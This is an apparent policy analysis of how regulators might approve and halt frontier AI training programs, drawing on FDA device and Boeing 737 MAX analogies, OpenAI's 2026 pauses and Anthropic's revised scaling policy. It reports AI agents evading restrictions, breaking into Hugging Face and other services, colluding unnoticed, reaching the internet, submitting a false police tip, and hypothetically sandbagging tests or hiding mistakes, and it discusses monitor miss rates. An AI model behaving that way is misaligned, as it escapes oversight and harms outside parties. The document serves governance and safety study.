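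The fourfold rule adapts to the pace of progress. In the policy's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. At twice that pace, it would take 3.8 months. However, staff must estimate how much more efficient a new method is, which is difficult when the method is a new kind of reinforcement learning rather than a better version of the old one. The time limit helped here because it needed no such estimate.

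Anthropic's current test is whether a public model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. This covers gains from any source, including methods that use little compute. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant and has set no numerical threshold. An analysis in a system card also counts, so each model that gets one can become the baseline for the next, and a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. The periodic Risk Reports reduce this problem because they cover every public model, regardless of how much it improves on the previous one.

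If a rule compares each model only with its predecessor, a company can avoid full reviews by releasing models often. Suppose the rule exempts any model whose time horizon is no more than 25 percent longer than its predecessor's. At the present pace, horizons grow by 25 percent in about five weeks. A company that released a model every month would lengthen the horizon by 21 percent each time and never need a full review, even though the horizon would be ten times as long after a year. If the rule instead compared each model with the last one that had a full review, the second release after that review would be 47 percent above the baseline and would need a full review.

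METR's template offers a version of the EU Code's rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer". For each risk, the developer compares a new model with a safe reference model that it knows well and has given no reason for concern in use. The new model may go through a lighter process if the developer identifies no new way it could cause harm, if its scores on quick tests are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and if no other known difference could materially raise the risk. Unless it was already on the market before July 10, 2025, a reference model must have had a full assessment, so a newer model that went through the lighter process can't serve as the reference for the next one.

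This is much stricter than asking whether a model is significantly better, and few frontier models would qualify, since developers usually train each one to beat the last. The rule suits smaller or cheaper versions. It is weakest in handling mistakes. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or fully assess the models that relied on it, and at the present pace horizons would more than triple in that time. The template separately requires the developer to restrict or withdraw a model whose risk is unacceptable, but the developer may not know that the risk is unacceptable until it has done the assessment.

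### Hip implants and a chain of similar devices

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device can usually sell it without a new clinical trial if it persuades the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market. The older device may have qualified the same way, so a device can reach the market through a chain of comparisons. These chains begin with devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the present system, and many of those devices had never had a safety review. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year this way, and most cause no serious problems.

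In 2005, the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, without a clinical trial. In some patients, the metal surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In British records, about 13 percent of these implants needed replacing within five years. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices to early metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many needed replacing.

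Each comparison in such a chain can be reasonable, such as one between a new cup and an old cup or a new metal head and an old one. But nobody had to show that this combination of parts worked in patients, and the failure of the early hips did not disqualify later hips based on them. In 2016 the FDA stopped clearing metal-on-metal total hips by comparison with older devices and required makers to prove each one safe and effective.

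The METR template would prevent most of this, because it bars long chains and counts bad experience with the reference model against the new one. Like the device system, it accepts older products as references without a full assessment. That matters less for AI, since a model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is no longer near the frontier. An AI regulator would therefore gain little by exempting old models and could require a full assessment of every reference.

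### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows a different failure, in which the changes interacted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate, under rules that let parts unaffected by a change meet older standards. The MAX's larger engines, mounted farther forward, tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down.

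In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so the software would also work at low speed. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not. The software also relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS repeatedly force down the noses of two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

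Boeing had a strong reason to present the MAX as a familiar aircraft. Airlines wanted to avoid expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required it. Any rule that gives lighter treatment to products similar to those already approved creates this incentive. An AI developer facing a three-month review for a new model and none for an update would have a good reason to call its next model an update.

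An international panel of aviation regulators recommended in 2019 that officials examine how changes affect the whole aircraft, not only the parts that changed. In AI, the equivalent danger comes as much from changes in how a model is used as from changes to the model itself. A developer might let an approved model edit training code, then increase the number of copies from 100 to 5,000, then allow each to run for a week without supervision. The weights would stay the same, and each step might look minor to the person who approves it. A sandbox test of the original model would provide little evidence about the combined effect of these changes. METR's template partly addresses this by requiring quick tests at each doubling of effective compute and before a developer gives a model new tools, opens it to new teams or has it run significant internal operations. Those tests would catch more if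 someone also compared the model's current access with its access at the last full review.

### Fixes that cannot wait

Full reviews of every change would prevent this kind of drift, but they would delay repairs. If a developer discovers that users can trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, a six-week review of the new filter leaves the model exploitable for those six weeks. Developers might also put off small improvements, or bundle them into large updates that are harder to examine. And reviewers who must look at everything have less time for the changes that matter, as Anthropic found with its three-month tests.

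The FDA usually doesn't require a new application when a maker changes a medical device's software solely to strengthen its cybersecurity, and makers can agree on other updates with the agency in advance through change control plans. But it is hard to decide what counts as a safety fix. Boeing added the MCAS software so that the 737 MAX would handle as the safety rules required, so a general exemption for safety improvements would have covered the software that caused the crashes.

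A narrower exemption would work better. The developer could immediately make any change that only takes something away from the model, such as blocking a class of requests, removing a tool or reducing the number of copies. It would tell the regulator within a day and run the usual quick tests afterward. Retraining would not qualify, even if its only purpose was to make the model refuse more requests, because it changes the weights and can alter unrelated behavior. A developer with an urgent problem that only retraining could solve would have to restrict the model until reviewers had examined the new version. The FAA did this with the MAX, keeping passengers off the unrepaired planes by grounding them for 20 months.

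## What happens when something unexpected appears partway through

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in one model can restrict that model at once. Someone then has to decide whether the rest of the program may continue, and that decision depends on how many of the approver's assumptions the fault has undermined.

### What a surprise can undermine

Anyone who approves a program relies on a forecast of the models' abilities, on safeguards, on tests, on a training method and on assumptions about the world outside the company. The table lists a suggested first response for when each of these fails or proves wrong, using the invented four-run program as an example.

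| What proves wrong | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast of ability | The second model gains 16 points instead of 10 | Continue with reporting, but start no larger run on the old forecast |
| A safeguard | The monitor misses a real attempt at sabotage | Suspend every run that relies on the monitor |
| The tests | The models recognize the hacking tasks and fail them on purpose | Suspend the whole program |
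| The training method | Reinforcement learning teaches the third model to hide its mistakes | Suspend that run and remove the method from the approved scope |
| The outside situation | Thieves steal a rival's weights with a technique that would also work here | Narrow the approved scope, for example to fewer copies, until security improves |

A wrong forecast is a fairly mild problem as long as the scores stay within their limits, because the regulator can still see how fast the models are improving. If a score passes its limit, the run has to stop. Tests that don't work are a worse problem. If a monitor breaks, the regulator still knows roughly what the models can do. But if the models have been hiding their abilities, the regulator can't trust any of the scores, including those that justified the earlier runs.

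Withdrawing the approval makes sense when the developer can't fix the problem within the plan. If nobody finds a way to stop the models from failing tests on purpose, for example, the regulator could never verify the conditions for the next run, and keeping the program suspended would only postpone the decision. The developer would have to apply again with a different plan.

One incident can undermine several assumptions, and staff often won't know at first which ones. The safest approach is to stop everything that might share the fault, then restart the work piece by piece as staff rule out causes. Stopping only the affected run and widening the pause later disrupts less work if the fault is isolated, but it leaves other runs exposed if they share it.

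### Who can stop the work and who can restart it

The less disruptive a stop is, the more people should be able to order it. Monitoring software can pause a single job and the staff on call can suspend a run, because a false alarm wastes only hours or days. Suspending a whole program is disruptive enough that the regulator should decide, or a board committee if the company approved the program itself. The company's head of safety should still be able to suspend the program for a few days while the regulator or committee considers the evidence. The developer can narrow the approved scope at any time, and the regulator can order it to do so. Only the body that granted an approval should withdraw it, after hearing from the developer.

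Restarting needs stricter rules. The team whose work has stopped has the most to gain from an optimistic reading of the evidence, so someone outside that team should decide. If the decision is late, the work should stay stopped, as a drug trial does under a clinical hold. The developer should be able to explain what went wrong and show that it has looked for the same fault elsewhere. People who did not build the repair should test it against the original failure and then try to defeat it in new ways. If nobody can find the cause, the developer might still resume a smaller version of the work, under limits that would contain the failure if it happened again.

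### OpenAI's surprises and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first surprise of the summer was that a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. This was the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI said on July 20 that, after suspending staff access, it had trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It had also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something nobody would have approved.

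OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

A replay is a sensible condition for restarting, but staff need many replays to show that the monitor catches the misbehavior reliably. OpenAI notes that a replay won't always reproduce the misbehavior, because the model's choices are partly random and the recreated environment is imperfect. If a model misbehaves in 30 percent of replays, staff need about 67 replays to see 20 attempts. Even if the monitor catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95 percent confidence).

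The break-in at Hugging Face also happened in July. OpenAI's models got into four other services too, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

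A stop condition only helps if someone is watching for the event that should trigger it, and here the stop came late. Forlini reports that the agents had been working together for months without the staff's knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, but not every job that used tools. That description may overstate the coverage, since METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when METR began testing.

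After a few days of evaluating Astra, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced this the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It announced on September 1 that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that confirmation before pausing work, it could have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under the weaker controls.

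When OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Forkast, the company said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", although some lower-risk training related to Astra had partly resumed. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the new, more secure environments. This was a good choice because halting all work would also have halted the research that might make it possible to end the pause.

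OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. A few days later it published a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Without its production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. That is a large improvement on a known problem, but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen.

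On September 20, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed both that this was impossible and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation, and tool-based use of its most capable models.

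OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but the wider pause may have started several days after the first stop. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to halt development just hours after disclosing on Friday, September 25, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. If Condon's timing is right, other runs may have relied on similar network restrictions for up to five days after OpenAI knew that one set had failed.

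OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, without internet access for frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and they found further weaknesses. An approver should expect a serious test to find weaknesses, since finding none would raise doubts about whether the attackers had tried hard enough.

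### Response times and costs

The monitoring system OpenAI described in August aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. The model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the activity is detected. By November the company had a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

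If a job uses 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds, they take 360,000 actions in an hour but only 3,500 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, so most of the delay may come from people trying to understand an alert. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has removed that delay for one kind of event by stopping the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. An approver could ask for automatic stops for other events that are easy to recognize and have no innocent explanation.

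OpenAI hasn't published a total cost for the summer's events, but it wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Experts told Forlini that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also has to pay for the extra compute its new monitoring uses, because it won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Idle hardware and delayed models may have cost more than either the investigation or the monitoring, but nobody has published an estimate.

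### Planned and improvised steps

OpenAI had planned for some of these events and improvised its response to others.

| Step | Already in place | Decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the long-running model | Limited, monitored access | When to suspend it, and what would justify restoring access |
| Stopping research jobs after the Hugging Face incident | No rule that OpenAI has cited | Which jobs to stop, and how to reopen them |
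| Restricting Astra on August 7 | A rule requiring safeguards during development at the Critical level | To apply the rule before confirming the level, and which safeguards to use |
| Pausing reinforcement learning and holding the largest run | The same rule, for work involving Astra | The length of the pause and the requirements for restarting |
| Stopping the run on September 20 | A safety case that assumed no access to the live internet | To extend the pause to other work |
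| Resuming on October 1 | Conditions OpenAI had announced during the pause | How much testing was enough |

The August 7 restrictions have the clearest basis in a public rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. The framework specified when the company had to act but included much less detail on what to do. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

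The broader August pause is harder to classify, but it probably resulted partly from the framework and partly from the company's judgment. Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI describes the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident, and the model behind most of that incident was not Astra.

By September OpenAI was better prepared. Its safety case had stated an assumption that was clearly either true or false, so when an agent reached the internet, nobody had to argue about whether the event was serious enough to count. OpenAI also announced that before resuming, it would need proof that it had closed the gap and more attack testing of the whole system. But it apparently had no rule that if network restrictions failed in one run, other runs that depended on them should stop immediately. The training guidelines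 it published on September 28 partly fix this by requiring a plan to suspend every affected run.

Both times, OpenAI decided for itself that the evidence was good enough to restart. An outside approver might have allowed the same restarts on the same dates, but it could also have asked, before August 28, for the kind of attack testing that OpenAI did in the autumn.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

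Anthropic's August Risk Report, published four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, said that Anthropic's most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* points out that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. A safeguard had therefore failed at both companies, but OpenAI had more reason to pause because its models had broken out of their environment and it had a new model that might be Critical.

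Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause. According to Axios, she thinks pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether that is two weeks or much longer. By that test, Anthropic could have been right to keep going if it already met the standard. METR's later review points to a different justification, the models' limited abilities, which would not apply to a stronger model.

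In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Government websites were among those affected, according to *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026). Anthropic also said it would improve its monitoring and report on its models' behavior more often.

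Anthropic narrowed the scope of its work without suspending any training run. This seems proportionate for the evaluations, because it removed the immediate danger and let other work continue. But some of the incidents came from ordinary internal use, which the suspension did not cover. Anthropic has to rely more on monitoring for that use, and its monitoring record is poor. In July one of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic may not have known about the tip when it decided in August that its safeguards were good enough.

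### The chance of a surprise in four runs

An approver can estimate the chance that a program will need to stop. Suppose each of the four runs has a 10 percent chance of a surprise serious enough to undermine the approval, and the runs are independent. The chance that all four avoid one is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so the chance of at least one surprise is about 34 percent. It would be about 19 percent if the risk per run were 5 percent, and about 59 percent if the risk were 20 percent. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that 10 percent may be too low, although outsiders don't know how many runs it had under way.

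The runs in a program are rarely independent, because they share monitors, tests, training methods and staff. Suppose the monitor has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that affects all four runs, and each run has its own 5.3 percent chance of another surprise. The total risk for each run is still 10 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.947), but the risk for the program differs from what it would be if the runs were independent.

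| | Independent causes | Partly shared causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run has a surprise | 34% | 23% | 10% |
| All four runs have one | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |
| The second run has one, if the first did | 10% | 53% | 100% |

Shared causes make a program less likely to have any surprise at all but much more likely to have one that affects every run. If the causes are independent, the developer can repair the first run and treat the second as no riskier than before. If they are partly shared, a surprise in the first run raises the risk to the second from 10 to 53 percent until staff find the cause. That is a strong argument for briefly suspending the other runs while they investigate, as OpenAI eventually did in September.

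These figures include surprises that nobody notices. If each of the four runs has an independent 10 percent risk of a surprise and staff miss 30 percent of them, the chance that the program contains at least one undetected surprise is about 11 percent (1 − 0.97⁴). If the runs share a flaw, the developer might repeat the same unnoticed failure in every run. Paying someone to look for undetected surprises could therefore be worth more than responding faster to the ones that set off an alarm.

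### Whether an approved program is harder to stop

One objection to approving a program is that it creates momentum. By the third run, the developer has bought chips, hired staff and promised models to customers. People also tend to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing a project because they have already spent money on it, even when they can't get the money back either way.

Momentum can arise without the sunk cost fallacy, however. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and will produce a model worth $1.5 billion to the developer, for a gain of $500 million. If the developer learns before it starts that the run would cause an expected $800 million of harm, it should cancel. But if it learns this after spending $800 million, finishing costs only another $200 million. The gain from finishing is now $1.3 billion, so the developer could reasonably continue even if it ignored the money already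 spent and counted all the harm. It would have even more reason to continue if it counted only the harm to itself.

A developer that pauses a training run keeps its latest checkpoint and can finish the run later, so it mainly loses time. If two idle weeks cost $50 million, and fixing a safeguard in that time removes a tenth of an expected $800 million in harm, the pause prevents $80 million of harm and is worth its cost. Momentum is therefore a bigger obstacle to cancelling a run than to pausing one, though staff who fear that any pause will become permanent may resist both.

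The objection also applies to release-level approval, arguably with more force. By the time someone decides whether to release a finished model, the developer has already paid for all of its training. Program-level approval requires a decision before each run, when most of the money for that run is unspent. But it adds pressure from later runs, since delaying the second run can disrupt the schedule for the third and fourth. Regulators may also be reluctant to suspend a program, because doing so means admitting that the plan they approved had a flaw. They could assign the re-review to different officials.

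Supporters of program-level approval can reply that stopping is easier when everyone has agreed in advance on what will stop the work. An engineer who pauses a run under such an agreement is following the plan, and does not have to persuade colleagues that the danger justifies stopping. Pfizer's same-day decision to abandon its heart drug torcetrapib suggests that this can work even when the stakes are high.

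A developer that expects pauses can also schedule time for them. In the invented program, allowing for one two-week pause would add less than 3 percent to the 18-month schedule. OpenAI said in September that it expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon, so it has reason to plan for that time. If a schedule has no slack, even a brief pause delays everything after it, and each manager whose work is late has a reason to argue that the alarm was false.

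OpenAI's record gives each side some support. The company stopped important work twice in three months, so spending and schedules don't make stopping impossible. But it had missed early signals before the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI believes its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position.

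Agreed conditions are least useful when something happens that nobody foresaw, which is also when it is hardest to argue for stopping. The developer can reduce this problem by listing the assumptions behind its approval as well as dangerous events. At OpenAI, the safety case assumed that no agent could reach the internet, so nobody needed to predict how one would. A plan could require that if a listed assumption turns out to be false, every run that depends on it is suspended until someone outside those runs has reviewed the evidence. Staff would still have to discover that the assumption was false. They could practice by having a colleague secretly break one in a harmless way, then measuring how long they take to notice and stop the affected work.

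## Whether commitments made in advance hold under competition

A stop condition protects people only if the developer still accepts it when a rival is about to pull ahead. Anyone who approves a program relies on promises the developer made months or years earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the best-known promises in the industry.

### The argument for committing early

People who write a rule before they know what they will lose by following it have less reason to make it lenient. A developer that decides in January how secure its next model must be doesn't yet know that the requirement will delay a profitable launch in June. But people who write rules early also know less about what will matter. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, but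 otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, worries that the old version drew the company's attention toward stopping thieves from copying model weights and away from many small, dull improvements to its general security.

A written commitment also lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do. This works only if they keep using the old text as the standard. If a company loosens a rule in May and obeys the looser rule in June, someone who checks its conduct against the current text will find no violation.

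The last premise is that companies that break a promise suffer for it. Karnofsky says that he and METR, who developed the idea of these policies in 2023, never needed the commitments to be unbreakable. They expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. This happened with Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers gave the filters priority largely because of the policy, which also helped persuade busy people in many departments to cooperate.

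The filters were affordable, though. Competition raises the cost of keeping a promise without necessarily raising the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company would lose $500 million in trust and business by breaking a promise. It will keep the promise if that takes $50 million of engineering, but probably not if it takes a year's pause that costs $10 billion.

### What could make a promise binding

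A law can add to the penalty for breaking a commitment, but a developer can avoid a fine under California's law by changing its framework before violating it. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a framework for its legal duties that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A contract gives another party the right to enforce a promise. For example, a developer could agree that its cloud provider will cut off a training run if an auditor has not approved the safeguards. But the provider earns money from the run, so it might prefer to waive that right. The contract would be stronger if the party holding the right gained nothing from letting the run continue.

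An independent board can refuse to change a rule just before a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them. Even a board with a veto won't help much if its members agree with the executives that stopping would let a less careful company take the lead.

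That leaves reputation, which was the main thing holding Anthropic to its policy in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. The promise had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI reports that Anthropic broadened this exception in the second version, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in asking the US government to act.

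Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the promise to pause. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports and keep a safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do. It moved the stronger requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. These include security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, and a strong argument that a model able to automate AI research won't cause a catastrophe. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to make a similar argument itself once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

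Both versions made exceptions based on what competitors do, but the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and must strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The default applies when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, so in that case work can now continue under the weaker safeguards.

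### The collective-action argument

Anthropic said it made the change because the total danger depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

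Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's work creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over some period, and its rivals' work together creates a 6 percent chance. If Anthropic stops, the total falls from about 7 percent to 6, unless its absence makes the rivals more dangerous. The rivals' risk would have to rise by about a sixth to cancel the benefit. If Anthropic's work created a 3 percent chance instead, the rivals' risk would have to rise by half. The argument for continuing is therefore weakest for a company far ahead of the others, because that company creates more of the danger and has less to lose by waiting.

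Karnofsky adds that a pause by one company might not persuade anyone. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial whose results it had not yet published, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain this uncertain for a long time, and fears that the public would see a pause during that period as a false alarm.

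He also thinks that the old policy discouraged honesty. Its next levels seemed to require security against state-backed thieves. He did not think Anthropic could achieve that within two years without something like a pause, possibly lasting for years, so staff had a strong reason not to conclude that a model had reached those levels. Later events give this some support. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected, not on any model it already had. This was much easier to say than it would have been under the old rules because the threshold now requires much less of the company, so Anthropic became more candid partly by giving up protection.

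### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, including in deciding whether to support the company. He grants that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later. But he thinks Anthropic has made future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments, and that readers should treat its new commitments as statements of intent.

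People disagree about whether Anthropic ever made a binding promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear. He now says he meant only that the text set clear lines, and that the company could still move them. Habryka replies that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

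Karnofsky points out that he always described such policies as having escape clauses, and that a voluntary pause was never his main aim. He accepts that many people got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for it. His account seems the fairest reading. The text allowed revisions, but a company that lets its staff describe a policy as binding gains trust by doing so, and should expect to lose some of it when the policy changes.

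GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund initially disliked the revision but came to view it more favorably. They compare three choices Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case it would have lost its position. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and added more reporting. They prefer the last because they consider honesty about limits better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

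Williams and Freund still see drawbacks. A company that breaks an explicit promise to pause attracts more scrutiny than one that reports a high risk and carries on. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some may now weaken theirs without adding the reporting. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have made more promises that it could keep on its own, such as a minimum budget for the safety work on its roadmap. A minimum budget would be a good test of the theory because its cost is predictable and doesn't depend on what rivals do.

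Mowshowitz and GovAI disagree less than their tone suggests, since both would rather a developer abandon a commitment openly than secretly. Habryka goes further and says Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, and that people should hold it responsible for having made the promise. Whichever of them is right, a developer's promise to stop for a year is worth little to someone approving a program unless somebody else can enforce it.

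Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Its six-week delay in November probably doesn't meet that standard, because it delayed general release, not development. But no rule required the delay, so a company can hold back a product even without a firm commitment to do so.

### Promises that depend on rivals

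Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning individual models that cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
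| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model on March 1 and needs four months to make it safe. It expects one careful rival to have a similar model on August 1 and one careless rival to have one on September 1. Anthropic has not said how long a lead must be to count as significant, so suppose the minimum is three months.

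On March 1 Anthropic is five months ahead, so it must delay. By May 1 its lead is down to three months, and soon afterward the duty to delay ends with only half the safety work done. The promise to match careful competitors doesn't apply either, because one of the two rivals is careless, so Anthropic may go ahead. Without the careless rival, Anthropic would have to keep waiting until its safeguards were as good as the careful rival's.

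A single careless company can thus release Anthropic from its duty to delay. Mowshowitz notes in a follow-up post that none of the clauses covers the situation he considers most likely, a close race against a strong competitor with weaker safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

### What a developer can know about its rivals

Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in. Public releases are a poor guide to rivals' capabilities, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have had powerful models that they did not plan to release. A rival could have a highly capable model for months before any outsider heard of it.

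Rivals' safeguards are even harder to judge. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not confidently rule out misalignment based on the company's risk report. Anthropic can hardly expect better evidence about a competitor that shows it only public documents, and it needs evidence about every relevant competitor. If it is 90 percent sure about each of four competitors, and the judgments are independent, it can be only about 66 percent sure about all four (0.9⁴). That would be a weak basis for claiming strong evidence, so this clause will seldom apply, even if most companies in the industry are careful.

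These questions may already be practical. Anthropic judged in November that its new model Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but its statement to investors suggests it expects a later model to cross it. OpenAI's latest model is beside Anthropic's at the top of Epoch's index, so the clause about being in the lead probably doesn't apply. The clause about careful competitors would need evidence that Anthropic is unlikely to have. An outside body with access to several companies, as METR had in its pilot study of four developers, could supply some of that evidence without revealing each company's secrets to the others.

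### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Companies could avoid this problem by all accepting the same limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (November 30, 2026), proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Earlier calls for shared rules include one in July from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies.

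This resembles the invented four-run program, with its maximum scores and safeguards due before each run, but it would apply to several companies. If they all obeyed it, a careful company would no longer fall behind by stopping. However, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a checker, each company would still have to guess whether the others were complying.

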